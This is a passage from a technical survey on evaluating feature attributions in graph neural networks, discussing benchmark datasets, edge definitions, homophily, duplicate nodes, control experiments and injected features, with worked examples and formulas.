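| Amazon Photo | same | 7,650 | 119,081 | 745 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Wisconsin | web pages, by hyperlink | 251 | 466 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Cornell | same | 183 | 280 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Texas | same | 183 | 279 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia articles, by hyperlink | 2,277 | 31,421 | 2,325 | 5 | 0.23 |
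| Squirrel | same | 5,201 | 198,353 | 2,089 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Actor | actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page | 7,600 | 26,752 | 931 | 5 | 0.22 |
| GitHub | developers who follow each other | 37,700 | 289,003 | 4,005 | 2 | – |
| German credit | clients with similar accounts | 1,000 | 22,242 | 27 | 2 | – |
| Recidivism | defendants with similar records | 18,876 | 321,308 | 18 | 2 | – |
| Credit defaulter | people with similar payments | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | 13 | 2 | – |
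| MUTAG (1,768 molecules) | bonded atoms | 29 | 30 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Benzene (12,000 molecules) | bonded atoms | 21 | 22 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Graph-SST2 (70,042 sentences) | grammatically related words | 10 | – | 768 | 2 | – |

Link counts differ between papers. Kipf and Welling list 5,429 links for Cora, while Sahoo and Mishra list 5,278, probably because the smaller figure counts each linked pair once. Agarwal and colleagues appear to count every chemical bond in both directions, so the table shows half their numbers.

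The homophily column should be compared with chance. If links were random and class $c$ held a share $p_c$ of the nodes, homophily would be about $\sum_c p_c^2$, which is at least one divided by the number of classes, or 0.20 for five classes. Chameleon, Squirrel and Actor are therefore close to what random links would give, whereas pages in Texas and Cornell link to their own class clearly less often than chance. People call all five graphs heterophilic, but in Texas a neighbour's class is evidence that a page belongs to a different class, while Squirrel's homophily gives no reason to expect this.

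### What a link means on each graph

CiteSeer and PubMed have the same form as Cora. CiteSeer's six topics are areas of computer science such as databases and information retrieval, and PubMed's three are type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes and experimental work on diabetes. PubMed's features are weights instead of zeros and ones. A word has a higher weight if it is frequent in the paper and rare in the others, and zero still means the word is absent. Edges in these graphs don't record the direction of a citation, so the prediction for a paper can depend on the words of later papers that cite it.

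In the co-authorship graphs, each node is a person, the features are keywords from that person's papers, and the label is the field in which the person is most active. Two linked authors have written at least one paper together, so that paper's keywords normally appear in both rows of the feature matrix. A keyword shared by two linked authors in Coauthor-CS may therefore be one piece of evidence counted twice, whereas a word shared by two linked papers in Cora is two pieces of evidence, because two sets of authors chose to use it.

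In Amazon Computers and Amazon Photo, nodes are products, features are words from customer reviews, and labels are product categories. Edges connect products that customers buy together. Most neighbours share a category, but the edge definition doesn't guarantee this, because customers buy products that complement each other, such as a camera and a bag. Computers has about 36 links per product, compared with about four per paper in Cora, so each product's own words are a much smaller part of what a typical layer averages.

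Hyperlinks join very different things in the two sets of web graphs. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, together called WebKB, contain pages from computer science departments, and the label is the kind of page: student, faculty, staff, course or project. A student's page links to an adviser and some courses, which explains the low homophily. Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles related to those animals. Their features are nouns that occur in the articles, but the label is one of five bands of monthly traffic. A reader can judge whether "syllabus" is a sensible sign of a course page, but hardly anyone could say which nouns should indicate a given level of traffic. Subject knowledge is therefore of little use on Chameleon and Squirrel, even when the words are known.

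Actor has a similar weakness. Its features are keywords from actors' Wikipedia pages, and Pei, Wei and colleagues (2020), who introduced the graph with *Geom-GCN*, derived the five classes from words on those pages too. Its edges link actors who appear on the same page, which is a loose connection, since two actors can be linked just by being on the same list of award winners.

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni et al., 2026) uses GitHub, Cora and BA-Shapes for the classification part of its benchmark of eight explanation methods. In the GitHub graph, nodes are software developers with attributes such as location, employer and starred projects, and the label is whether they work on the web or on machine learning. Edges represent following, which is a choice, like citing, but people also follow friends and celebrities.

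Some graphs mix several edge definitions. *SliceGX* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of product reviews for detecting fraudulent reviews, where two reviews can be linked because they share a reviewer, concern the same product or are close in time. If a word in a neighbouring review contributes to the label "fraud", it matters a great deal whether the same person wrote both reviews or they merely appeared in the same week. No attribution method can recover this information from a graph that stores all three relations as identical links.

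In the molecule datasets, each atom has a 1 in the column for its element and zeros elsewhere. These features are easy to read but often too coarse to express the answer. In the Benzene dataset, for example, the task is to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, which is six carbon atoms in a circle. A carbon atom has the same features inside the ring as outside it, so even the best ranking of features over the whole molecule only puts carbon first and doesn't show whether the carbons form a ring. Molecules are therefore a poor choice for testing which features a method selects, though they are reasonable for testing which atoms it selects.

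Graph-SST2 turns short pieces of film reviews into graphs. The nodes are words, a parser supplies the grammatical links between them, and the label is whether the text is positive or negative. Each word's features are the numbers that a language model assigns to it. The network sizes that Feng and colleagues report imply that each word has 768 features, which is the vector length of the language model BERT. Their GIN for Graph-SST2 has 226,200 more parameters than their GIN for the mutagenicity molecules, whose atoms have 14 features. With 300 hidden units, that difference amounts to 754 additional inputs.

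### Links computed from the features

Most of the links described so far exist independently of the feature matrix, because someone cited a paper or bought a camera. In the German credit, recidivism and credit defaulter graphs, the researchers computed the links from similarities between people. Agarwal and colleagues describe links between bank clients with similar credit accounts, defendants with similar criminal records and demographics, and card holders with similar spending and payments. The labels are, respectively, good or bad credit risk, bail or no bail, and whether the person will default on the next payment.

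An attribute can then influence the output both as an input to the network and by determining which people are neighbours. Suppose a bank links two clients if their loans differ by less than 1,000 euros. A simple network scores each client's risk by averaging the number of late payments across the client and their neighbours. One client has no late payments and borrows 5,000 euros. Her two neighbours borrow 4,800 and 5,300 euros and have one late payment each, so her score is ⅔. If she had borrowed 9,000 euros, her neighbours would have been two clients with no late payments, and her score would have been 0.

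The size of the loan made all the difference, but the network gives it a weight of zero. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all hold the links fixed when they score features, so they all give the loan amount a score of zero. This is faithful to the network and misleading about the bank's procedure. In symbols, the output is $f(X, A(X))$. If the links had continuous weights, the full effect of feature $i$ of client $u$ would be

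$$\frac{df}{dx_{ui}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ui}} + \sum_{v,w} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{vw}}\,\frac{\partial A_{vw}}{\partial x_{ui}}$$

and the usual methods start from the first term only. With links that are either present or absent, the second term isn't even a derivative, because a link appears or disappears at a threshold. The only way to measure that part is to change the attribute, rebuild the links and run the network again.

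A removal test has the same ambiguity. If the tester sets the loan amount to zero and keeps the links, the client's neighbours stay the same. If the tester also rebuilds the links, the client gets a new set of neighbours, and quite possibly none, since few clients have a loan amount of zero. Both tests are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a paper that uses these graphs should state which one it reports.

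The distinction matters most for the attributes that auditors care about. Demographics helped determine which defendants are neighbours in the recidivism graph, so an attribution score near zero for age or sex doesn't show that the predictions are independent of it. Agarwal and colleagues measure fairness by changing a protected attribute and comparing the explanations before and after. They report results for their synthetic ShapeGGen graphs, where the links are created before the features, so changing a feature can't affect the links. On the recidivism graph, the same test with fixed links would change a defendant's recorded sex but keep the neighbours chosen partly from the original demographics.

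One advantage of these graphs is that their columns have names, such as "loan duration" and "credit history". A tester who wants to use them for feature attribution could leave an attribute out of the similarity calculation but keep it as an input. The attribute would then affect the output only through the network, so a fixed-link attribution would cover all of its effect.

### Whether the network needs the features at all

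As with ShapeGGen, a network may hardly use a real dataset's features, however readable they are. Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, checked this by training further networks after spoiling either the features or the links. The test accuracies on PubMed and Photo, in per cent, were:

| Input to the network | PubMed | Photo |
|---|---|---|
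| Real features, real links | 88.85 | 94.04 |
| Real features, no links | 88.65 | 88.73 |
| Random numbers as features, real links | 76.23 | 89.92 |
| Features shuffled among the nodes, real links | 47.42 | 66.76 |
| Real features, random links | 67.07 | 30.52 |

On PubMed, the links added only 0.2 points to the score of an ordinary network given the words alone. On Photo, a network given random numbers instead of the words was right about 90% of the time, slightly more often than one given the words without the links. Random numbers can work this well because each product keeps the same ones, so they identify the product and the network can learn which groups of products tend to be neighbours.

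A network trained on the real Photo data may still use the words, but high accuracy is no evidence that it does, and a faithful attribution could reasonably assign them little importance. On PubMed, a network is much less able to reach high accuracy without using the words. The comparison between the two graphs is slightly inexact because Navarro and colleagues used a GCN for the citation graphs and a GIN for the Amazon ones.

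The WebKB graphs belong in the same group as PubMed. Navarro and colleagues report that a neural network that ignores the links performs about as well on them as the graph network, and sometimes better. The words therefore matter on Texas and Cornell, though a tester who looked only at the homophily column might have dismissed both graphs.

### Which features a person can read

Each feature column in Cora stands for a word, but the files that most people download number the columns without naming them. An attribution method applied to these files returns something like "word 42", which can be matched to an actual word only if a record linking column numbers to words has survived.

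PubMed is the easiest of the text graphs because its original release includes the words, in shortened form. This is how Li and Saúde could list "insulindepend" and "iddm" among their keywords. Sahoo and Mishra state that they used the original published vocabularies for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Where the texts are available but the word list is not, a tester can often reconstruct the list by finding, for each column, the word that occurs in exactly the papers with a 1 in that column. This requires the same shortening rules that the compilers used, and it fails for words that always occur together, but a few correct matches in unrelated columns would be good evidence that the procedure works.

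The co-authorship and Amazon graphs also come from text, so the same approach applies in principle, but someone would first have to trace the rows back to individual authors and products. Sahoo and Mishra treated Chameleon and Squirrel as anonymous and left them out of their study with human raters.

Errors in a list of feature names can also go unnoticed. Nerini and colleagues include a module that turns attributions into sentences, such as one saying that a loan application failed because of a high debt-to-income ratio. The module looks up each feature's name in a dictionary that the user supplies. If that dictionary is off by one column, the sentences will all be false but just as fluent. The benchmark's numerical scores would not change, because they depend only on column numbers.

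A graph with anonymous features can still be used for some purposes. A tester can remove column 42 and measure the drop in accuracy without knowing what the column stands for, but can't notice that it is an author's name or that a keyword has ended up under the wrong disease.

Learned embeddings, such as the 768 numbers per word in Graph-SST2, are a different case, because there is no name to recover. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Take any rotation matrix $R$, replace the features $X$ by $XR$, and replace the first layer's weights $W$ by $R^\top W$. Then

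$$(XR)(R^\top W) = XW$$

so the network's output is the same for every input. The feature scores are not. With features (1, 1) and weights (1, 1), input times gradient gives each feature a score of 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the features are $(\sqrt2, 0)$, the weights are $(\sqrt2, 0)$, and the scores are 2 and 0. The word, the network and the prediction are the same as before, but one "feature" now gets all the credit.

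The scores add up to 2 in both cases. The sum generally stays the same for input times gradient and for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so a total per node is meaningful even where the separate scores aren't. Feng and colleagues compute a score for every feature and add up the scores of each node. On Graph-SST2 this gives one score per word of the sentence, which is easy to read. But this is attribution to nodes, so good results are no evidence that a method can rank features.

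The GitHub graph exists in both forms. The original has 4,005 attributes, while PyTorch Geometric, on which Nerini and colleagues built their own library, distributes a version with 128 unnamed numerical columns. If a paper identifies its dataset only as "GitHub", readers can't tell which version its feature scores refer to.

### High ratings for features nobody could read

Even a single paper can be inconsistent about which features are readable. Sahoo and Mishra name PubMed and Amazon as examples of graphs with semantic feature names, where the generated rules are directly interpretable, but in the next passage they list PubMed, Computers and Photo as datasets with anonymous feature indices. Their appendix describes all five datasets in the human study as semantically interpretable, then labels those same three as anonymous below the results table.

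This affected the ratings that volunteers, mostly graduate students and collaborators, gave the language model's rules. The average accuracy ratings out of 5 were 4.79 for Photo, 4.59 for Computers, 4.57 for PubMed, 4.48 for Cora and 4.38 for CiteSeer. All three datasets listed as anonymous scored higher than the two whose feature names were available. The five datasets ranked in the same order for usefulness in auditing.

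These gaps are small, and only three rules came from PubMed, so the order may be partly due to chance. But if raters had been checking the rules against the features, rules based on unnamed columns should have done worse, and they did not.

Either the names were available after all and the label "anonymous" is a mistake, or the language model could write its text without them. Its instructions included a description of the dataset and the name of the class. A model told to describe a category of camera equipment can write an accurate sentence about it whatever the feature list contains. The published rule for CiteSeer's database class suggests that something like this happened, since it includes a stability score that isn't in the list of features. That score may have come from the dataset description or from somewhere else, but it can't have come from the ranking of words.

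The raters saw the class label, the top five features and the rule, and for accuracy they had to say whether the rule correctly described the class. They could answer that from the label and the rule alone, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that they included no controls with shuffled features. An easy control would be to give the language model the top words of a different class, or random column numbers, and have people rate those rules as well. If the ratings stay above 4, they measure the language model's general knowledge.

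Agreement between the raters also doesn't show that they could tell a better rule from a worse one. Sahoo and Mishra report that pairs of raters were within one point of each other 86.9% of the time, and take this as a sign of a coherent signal. But when over 93% of all ratings are 4 or 5, two people who rate independently and without reading anything will be within one point at least 0.93 × 0.93 = 86% of the time. The statistics that correct for chance were close to zero (0.05 on average for one and 0.08 for the other), though Sahoo and Mishra are right that such statistics behave badly when nearly everyone gives high marks.

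### Duplicate articles, tiny classes and inconsistent counts

The best-known fault in these datasets is the duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel. In *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, Platonov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) found that both graphs contain many nodes with the same neighbours and the same traffic figures. A random split of the articles often puts one copy in the training set and another in the test set. They released cleaned versions, which reduce Chameleon from 2,277 nodes to 890 and Squirrel from 5,201 to 2,223. Many published networks were less accurate on the cleaned data.

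Duplicates are a bigger problem for evaluating feature attribution than for measuring accuracy. If a test article has a duplicate in the training set, a network can recognise the shared neighbourhood and use the label it memorised, without having to learn which nouns go with high traffic. A faithful attribution of that prediction would show that no noun matters much, or would pick out the nouns that identify the neighbourhood. The tester would see a meaningless list and a low removal score, and might blame the method. Sahoo and Mishra report the node counts of the uncleaned graphs, although their paper appeared three years after the duplicates became known.

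The WebKB graphs are small. Texas has 183 pages and 1,703 words, so many words will separate the classes in the training data by chance, and two equally accurate networks can rely on different words. If a fifth of the pages are used for testing, one page changes the accuracy by almost three points. Accordingly, Navarro and colleagues' results have a standard deviation of 7.8 points on Cornell, compared with 0.5 on Cora. Sahoo and Mishra build their class rankings from ten pages per class, but one of the five classes in Texas has only one page, so any ranking for it describes at most that page.

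With molecular datasets, it is hard to know which data a paper used. Feng and colleagues use all 4,337 molecules of the mutagenicity collection. Agarwal and colleagues use 1,768 of them, which they call MUTAG, keeping only those whose label matches the presence or absence of a few chemical groups known to cause mutations. The discarded 59% are presumably molecules that are mutagenic without any of those groups or harmless in spite of one. Trimming makes the reference answer far more believable, because a network can reach full accuracy by looking for the groups. It also makes the task easier than the real one, and results on the two versions aren't comparable. For another of their datasets, Alkane-Carbonyl, Agarwal and colleagues report 1,125 molecules in the text and 4,326 in the table of statistics.

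A tester who replaces a faulty graph may lose the readable features. Platonov and colleagues also published five new heterophilic graphs, which are larger and free of the duplicates. In three of them, the features are word embeddings or averages of word embeddings. One of these graphs links the words of a Wikipedia article, one links Amazon products, and one links users of a question-and-answer site. These three are clearly better than Chameleon and Squirrel for comparing the accuracy of networks, but a tester who needs named features would have to build a new feature matrix from the words of the underlying text.

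## How the edge definition changes the attribution

A network that averages over neighbours can rank a node's features differently when only the links change. A model with two features isolates this effect, whereas two real graphs also differ in their words, classes and sizes.

### One node with two sets of links

Changing a node's edges can reverse the ranking of feature contributions, even if the node's own features and the model's weights stay the same. For example, suppose a linear model averages each feature over a node and its neighbours, then multiplies the two averages by the weights (2, 3). Node A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1), C has (1, 1) and D has (0, 0). If A links only to B, the averages are (½, ½), and the features contribute 1.0 and 1.5 to A's output. If A links to C and D instead, the averages are (⅔, ⅓) and the contributions are 1.33 and 1.0, so the first feature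 now contributes more than the second.

Part of each contribution comes from A's own features and part from its neighbours'. For feature $j$ of a node $v$ with $d_v$ neighbours $N(v)$, the contribution is

$$c_j(v) = \frac{w_j\,x_{vj}}{d_v+1} \;+\; \frac{w_j}{d_v+1}\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_{uj}$$

which gives the following split:

| A links to | Feature | From A itself | From neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
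| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new links change both the neighbours and the divisor. A's own share of feature 1 falls from 1.00 to 0.67 only because A now has two neighbours instead of one.

An attribution that covers only A's own features does not show the flip. *ReconXF* (2025), which studies how attackers can reconstruct a private graph from published explanations, includes one such score, the gradient of a node's output with respect to its own features. In the example, this gradient is (1, 1.5) with the link to B and (0.67, 1) with the links to C and D, so feature 2 ranks first in both cases. Multiplying this gradient by A's own inputs ranks feature 1 first in both cases.

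The divisor also makes the effect of a single link ambiguous. D's features are all zero, so blocking its message changes nothing as long as the model still divides by three. Deleting the link before the model averages leaves only two nodes, so the contributions rise to 2.0 and 1.5. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) defines separate Integrated Gradients scores for these two operations and points out that they can rank links differently, even though both start from the same intact network. Anyone who measures a link's effect by removing it should therefore state which operation they used.

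The architecture affects whether the ranking flips. A GIN can give a node's own features extra weight through a parameter $\epsilon$. If the model adds $\epsilon$ times A's own features to the average, the contributions with the link to B become $1 + 2\epsilon$ and 1.5. When $\epsilon$ is above 0.25, feature 1 ranks first under both sets of links.

### Retraining on the new links

So far the weights have stayed at (2, 3), as if the links had been changed after training. Training on the new graph changes the weights too. Suppose the target outputs for A, B, C and D are 2, 3, 5 and 0, which are the outputs the weights (2, 3) produce when there are no links. A least-squares fit with the links A–C and A–D gives weights of about (2.33, 3.29), and the contributions to A's output become 1.56 and 1.10.

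With A–B as the only link, the fit has no unique solution. The averaged features are (½, ½) for A and B, (1, 1) for C and (0, 0) for D. The two columns are identical, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, which is 5. Weights of (2, 3) and (3, 2) fit equally well but rank the features in opposite orders. The features would be easy to distinguish without links, but with this link their ranking depends on how training started, as it did with constant features.

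### What homophily does to the mixture

Consider a graph with two equally large classes, where every node has $d$ neighbours and a share $h$ of them belong to the node's own class. A word occurs in a fraction $p$ of the nodes in one class and a fraction $q$ in the other. After averaging, the expected difference between the classes is

$$(p-q)\,\frac{1 + d\,(2h-1)}{d+1}$$

With four neighbours and a homophily of 0.81, as in Cora, the fraction is 0.70. The word loses some of its contrast, but averaging over five papers reduces random variation by a factor of about 2.2 if the papers use the word independently. Overall, the averaged word is a better sign of the class than the word in a single paper.

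The fraction is zero at a homophily of 0.375, so averaging removes the difference between the classes, however large it was in the original features. At 0.11, the value for Texas, the fraction is −0.42. The word is then more common in the neighbourhoods of the class where it is less common overall, like "crossover" in the rewired five-paper graph, so a network that receives only averages learns a weight with the opposite sign. Texas has five classes rather than two, so the exact values don't apply, but the sign can reverse in the same way.

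A network that treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours' can give a word a positive weight in the node and a negative weight in the neighbours. The two contributions may nearly cancel in a neighbourhood total, so the word would seem unimportant even though the network uses it in both places. Reporting the two contributions separately is therefore safer on heterophilic graphs.

In *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of averaging node features. They replaced each node's features with local averages in one version of each dataset, and with the difference between the node's features and those of its surroundings in another. Averages clearly hurt performance on Actor, Cornell, Wisconsin and Texas, and differences worked better. On Texas, the network did considerably better with the differences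 than with the original features.

Homophily usually describes labels, but linked nodes can also be more alike in some features than in others. Suppose customers buy a camera together with a lens, and a laptop together with a mouse. The word "tripod" appears only in reviews of the camera and the lens, and "disappointed" only in reviews of the camera and the laptop. Averaging over each linked pair leaves "tripod" at 1 for the camera and lens and 0 for the laptop and mouse. "Disappointed" becomes 0.5 for all four products, so the network can no longer use it to tell them apart. A single homophily figure for the graph doesn't show this difference between the two words.

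Navarro and colleagues chose a GIN for the Amazon graphs because they expected such a mixture there. Words about the product should be similar across links, but positive and negative reviews of the same kind of product may use different words.

### Three networks to train first

Before computing any attribution, a tester should train three networks on the same split of the data and tune them with equal care:

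- one with the features but no links, which is an ordinary neural network;
- one with the links but uninformative features;
- the full network.

If the network without links does as well as the full one, the features are enough for the task, and a ranking of them is worth testing. If the network without features does as well, the full network may barely use the features. If both do about as well as the full network, as on Photo, we can't tell from the accuracies which source the full network uses. If only the full network does well, the task depends on how features and links combine, and a list of features alone leaves out much of the explanation.

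It makes sense to run the test with both constant and random features, which are two ways to make features uninformative. Constant features leave the network only the pattern of links to use, while random numbers also let it identify individual nodes, as they did on Photo.

These controls show only what a network could learn from the data. To find out what the trained full network does, the tester has to shuffle its features or replace its links without retraining it.

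### Reliance on links and features in 49 datasets

Liu and colleagues ran controls of this kind on 49 datasets. They created 13 altered versions of each dataset where the computation allowed it, trained the same kind of network on each version, and reported performance as a percentage of that on the original. One version has no links, and another gives every node the same constant feature. Two others replace the features with each node's number of links or with a single random number. Another rewires half the links at random without changing any node's number of links. They then grouped datasets with similar percentages.

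Across the 24 datasets where the network has to generalise to new graphs, reliance on features and links varied widely. Performance depended mainly on features for graphs made from images, but almost entirely on links for several graphs of collaborations and online discussions. On the 25 datasets where the network classifies nodes within one large graph, removing all links reduced performance surprisingly little. The largest drop was on a graph of Flickr images, where the network kept 92% of its original performance.

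These 25 datasets include most of the graphs someone would consider for testing feature attribution. Liu and colleagues sort them into three groups. On Actor, Cornell and Wisconsin, the network performs worse without the real features, and using the number of links instead doesn't make up for the loss. On the citation and co-authorship graphs, the network also performs worse without the features, but the number of links makes up for some of the loss. On the Amazon graphs and GitHub, the network does well without the features and also without the links.

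The percentages understate the losses. The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, and guessing scores 0.5. If the full network scores 0.90, then 92% of that is 0.83, and the network has lost almost a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Percentages of accuracy also understate the loss. Without links, the network that Navarro and colleagues trained on Photo kept 94% of its accuracy but made nearly twice as many errors.

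Graphs with the same edge definition can fall into different groups, which matters more for choosing datasets. Chameleon and Squirrel both link Wikipedia articles by hyperlink, but only Squirrel is in the group that does well without features. Texas is in a different group from Cornell and Wisconsin, although all three contain the same kind of web page. A tester therefore can't infer from the label "hyperlink graph" how much a network will rely on the words. Duplicate articles in Chameleon and Squirrel may have affected the results for those two graphs.

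The two studies also seem to disagree about Texas. Liu and colleagues report that removing the features does little harm there and conclude that the links alone are enough. Navarro and colleagues found that random features did far more damage than random links. The studies used different networks, measures and replacement features, and Texas is very small, so it is hard to say which result to trust. A tester using Texas should rerun the controls with the network under test.

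Liu and colleagues used the same network design for every dataset, then repeated the analysis with five other designs. The results of any two designs correlated above 0.9, which is good evidence that the differences between datasets don't come from one particular architecture. But the correlation concerns overall performance, and two networks that rely on features equally overall can still rank the words differently.

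### Shuffling one feature at a time

Navarro and colleagues measure the importance of individual features. They take a network with weights $\Theta$, shuffle the values of feature $m$ among the nodes, keep the links and all other features as they are, and record the loss of accuracy:

$$\delta_m = \mathrm{Acc}\big(y,\, f(X; A, \Theta)\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(y,\, f(\tilde X^{(m)}; A, \Theta)\big)$$

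Here $y$ holds the true labels and $\tilde X^{(m)}$ is the feature matrix with column $m$ shuffled. The score is an average over ten shuffles, computed on validation nodes. Shuffling changes the feature at every node, so the score combines the contribution of a node's own feature with that of its neighbours' features. It also measures correct answers rather than the network's output, so a word that leads the network into mistakes can get a negative score even if the network relies on it strongly.

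To test the score, Navarro and colleagues kept only the top 2% of features (5% on PubMed and the Amazon graphs), retrained the network and measured its accuracy. For comparison they ranked features in several other ways. One was by how much information each feature carries about the label, without looking at the links. Another measured the same thing after averaging each feature over neighbours. The accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, include:

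| Features kept | Cora | PubMed | Photo | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.83 | 88.85 | 94.04 | 82.70 |
| Top by shuffling | 79.19 | 87.11 | 93.59 | 72.97 |
| Top by setting to zero | 76.05 | 86.11 | 93.48 | 64.86 |
| Top by information about the label | 66.83 | 85.96 | 93.56 | 65.41 |
| Top by information after averaging | 72.73 | 83.80 | 93.02 | 61.08 |
| Random | 39.76 | 70.71 | 91.99 | 58.49 |

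On Cora, 29 well-chosen words give 79% accuracy and 29 random ones give only 40%, so the choice of words matters a great deal. On Photo, 37 random words reach 92%, so the test can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. This was predictable from the controls. On Texas, the shuffling score appears to have a clear lead, but its standard deviation is 9.2 points. High accuracy in this table shows that the selected words are useful to a retrained network, but not that the original network relied on them.

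In a second experiment, Navarro and colleagues dropped half of the remaining features at regular intervals during training. On Cora, with 6.25% of the features left, shuffling did slightly better than the information measures. On Photo it reached 83.5%, compared with 91.1% and 92.0% for the two information measures. It did worse than both on Photo and Computers at all three sizes they report. They describe the method as competitive or superior, which is too generous for these two graphs. When a network can predict so much from the links, shuffling one of 745 words probably changes very few of the 765 validation predictions, which would make the ranking mostly noise.

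They also argue that the score adapts to the kind of graph. On Wisconsin, features with high scores tend to differ across links (a correlation of −0.66 with one measure of feature homophily), which they say is expected on a heterophilic graph. But the same correlation is −0.65 on Cora, which is strongly homophilic, so heterophily can't explain it. Word frequency might explain it, because a rare word is absent from both ends of nearly every link, which makes it look homophilic, and shuffling it affects few predictions.

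Their theory supports the more general point that links matter. For a GCN, they derive an upper bound on how far the outputs can differ from those on an ideal graph, where no link joins different classes and all nodes of a class have the same features. The bound depends on how the links and features line up, so a feature that separates the classes well by itself can help little once the network averages over links. To justify shuffling, they compare the bounds with and without it. The difference between two upper bounds doesn't determine how much accuracy will fall, so the comparison motivates the score but doesn't guarantee it.

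The effect of the edge definition cannot be separated from the effect of the network, because Navarro and colleagues used a different architecture for each kind of graph. They used a GCN for the small citation graphs, a GIN for the Amazon graphs, and TAGCN, which can combine information from several steps away, for the web pages. Choosing a suitable network for each graph is sensible if the goal is accuracy. They attribute the weaker results of setting features to zero on web pages to heterophily, but these could just as well be due to TAGCN, and on Wisconsin the gap is under one point. They acknowledge that the meaning of the scores may change with the model.

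### The same nodes under different links

A cleaner design keeps the nodes, features, labels, data split and architecture fixed and changes only the edges. Several multi-relation datasets make this possible. In ACM, two papers can be neighbours because they share an author or a subject. In IMDB, two films can share an actor or a director. In DBLP, two authors can share a paper, a venue or a term. Researchers usually combine these relations in one network, but they can also build a separate graph from each.

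The tester would first train a network on one set of links, say shared actors, and split each word's contribution into the node's own part and its neighbours' part. Running the same network with the director links would show how much the ranking changes through mixing alone, as with the fixed weights (2, 3). Training a new network on the director links would add the effect of the new weights. Repeating these steps with two or three architectures would separate the effect of the links from the effect of the architecture.

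Some of the change in ranking would occur without a new edge definition, because two networks trained on the same links from different random starts also rank words differently. The difference between edge sets therefore has to be larger than the difference between starts. The number of links is another confounder, because researchers share a venue with far more people than they share a paper with, and each additional neighbour reduces the node's own contribution. Random rewiring that keeps each node's number of links, as Liu and colleagues used, is a suitable comparison. Links based on shared terms in DBLP need extra care because the node features are also keywords, so the features partly determine the links.

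No published study seems to have compared feature attributions in this way, though the large literature on ACM, DBLP and IMDB may contain one under a different description. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* comes fairly close but concerns the importance of links in one graph, not the ranking of features under several edge sets. For now, the claim that edge definitions change feature rankings on real data rests on the algebra and on comparisons between graphs that differ in many other ways.

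Synthetic graphs could fill part of the gap. *Synthetic Graph Generation to Benchmark Graph Learning* (Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues, 2021) presents a generator with separate settings for how strongly the links and the features indicate a node's group. The groups in the features can match those in the links, subdivide them or merge them. In one experiment they balanced the two signals so that each was equally useful alone, which is a good starting point for testing whether an attribution reflects a shift from one to the other. When they varied the signals in node classification, the networks' accuracy depended more on the features than on the links.

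These generated features also have no names, but Tsitsulin and colleagues mention earlier work that inserted features from real datasets into generated graphs to control homophily. A tester could keep Cora's words and labels, generate a series of link sets that raise homophily from 0.1 to 0.8, and find the level at which "reward" and "policy" swap places in the ranking.

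## Getting a correct answer on a real graph

Cora includes words, citations and labels, but no list of the words a trained network uses. To get at least part of the correct answer, testers can add an artificial feature that the network will almost certainly learn to use, replace the trained network with one whose rule they wrote themselves, or take the answer from a field such as chemistry, where experts know what determines the label.

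### Injecting a feature

An injected feature is an artificial column that the tester adds to a real dataset, with a known correlation to one class. Sahoo and Mishra use one to test GRAFT, their method for class rankings.

GRAFT averages absolute Integrated Gradients scores over ten nodes per class. It first picks the node whose representation just before the output layer is closest to the class average, then repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already picked.

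For a given network, this selection always produces the same ten nodes and hence the same ranking. When Sahoo and Mishra drew the ten nodes at random, the top-20 lists for Cora had an average Jaccard index of only 0.19. However, GRAFT favours unusual nodes. Sahoo and Mishra prove that the ten nodes approximate the average over the whole class, but the proof assumes that each one represents the same number of others. Suppose 91 of a class's 100 papers are close together and the other nine are far from them and from one another. GRAFT then picks one ordinary paper and nine outliers, so the 91 ordinary papers get a tenth of the weight.

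For the test, Sahoo and Mishra add a binary feature that is 1 with probability $1-\sigma$ in the target class and $\sigma$ in every other class. They train a new network on the extended data and look up the feature's rank in the target class, counting a place in the top 20 as detection. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the ranks were:

| Dataset | Rank with GCN | Other classes listing it | Rank with GAT | Other classes listing it |
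|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 4 of 6 | – | – |
| CiteSeer | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| PubMed | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Actor | 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Squirrel | 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 4 |

The feature was in the top three in all 11 pairs of dataset and architecture, and first in nine. A random ranking of Cora's 1,434 columns would put it in the top three about once in 480 tries. Sahoo and Mishra's explanation for the two exceptions is that links dominate on Actor and Squirrel. That can't be the whole explanation, because GAT put the feature first on both graphs. Each result comes from a single training run, and there are no results for GraphSAGE or GIN. The lack of GIN results is more serious, because on Cora the choice of attribution method made the most difference for GIN.

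### How strong the injected signal is

With seven equally large classes, a paper has a probability of 1/7, or 0.14, of belonging to the target class $c_0$ before anyone looks at its features. If the injected feature $z$ is present, the probability becomes

$$P(c_0 \mid z=1) = \frac{1-\sigma}{(1-\sigma) + 6\sigma}$$

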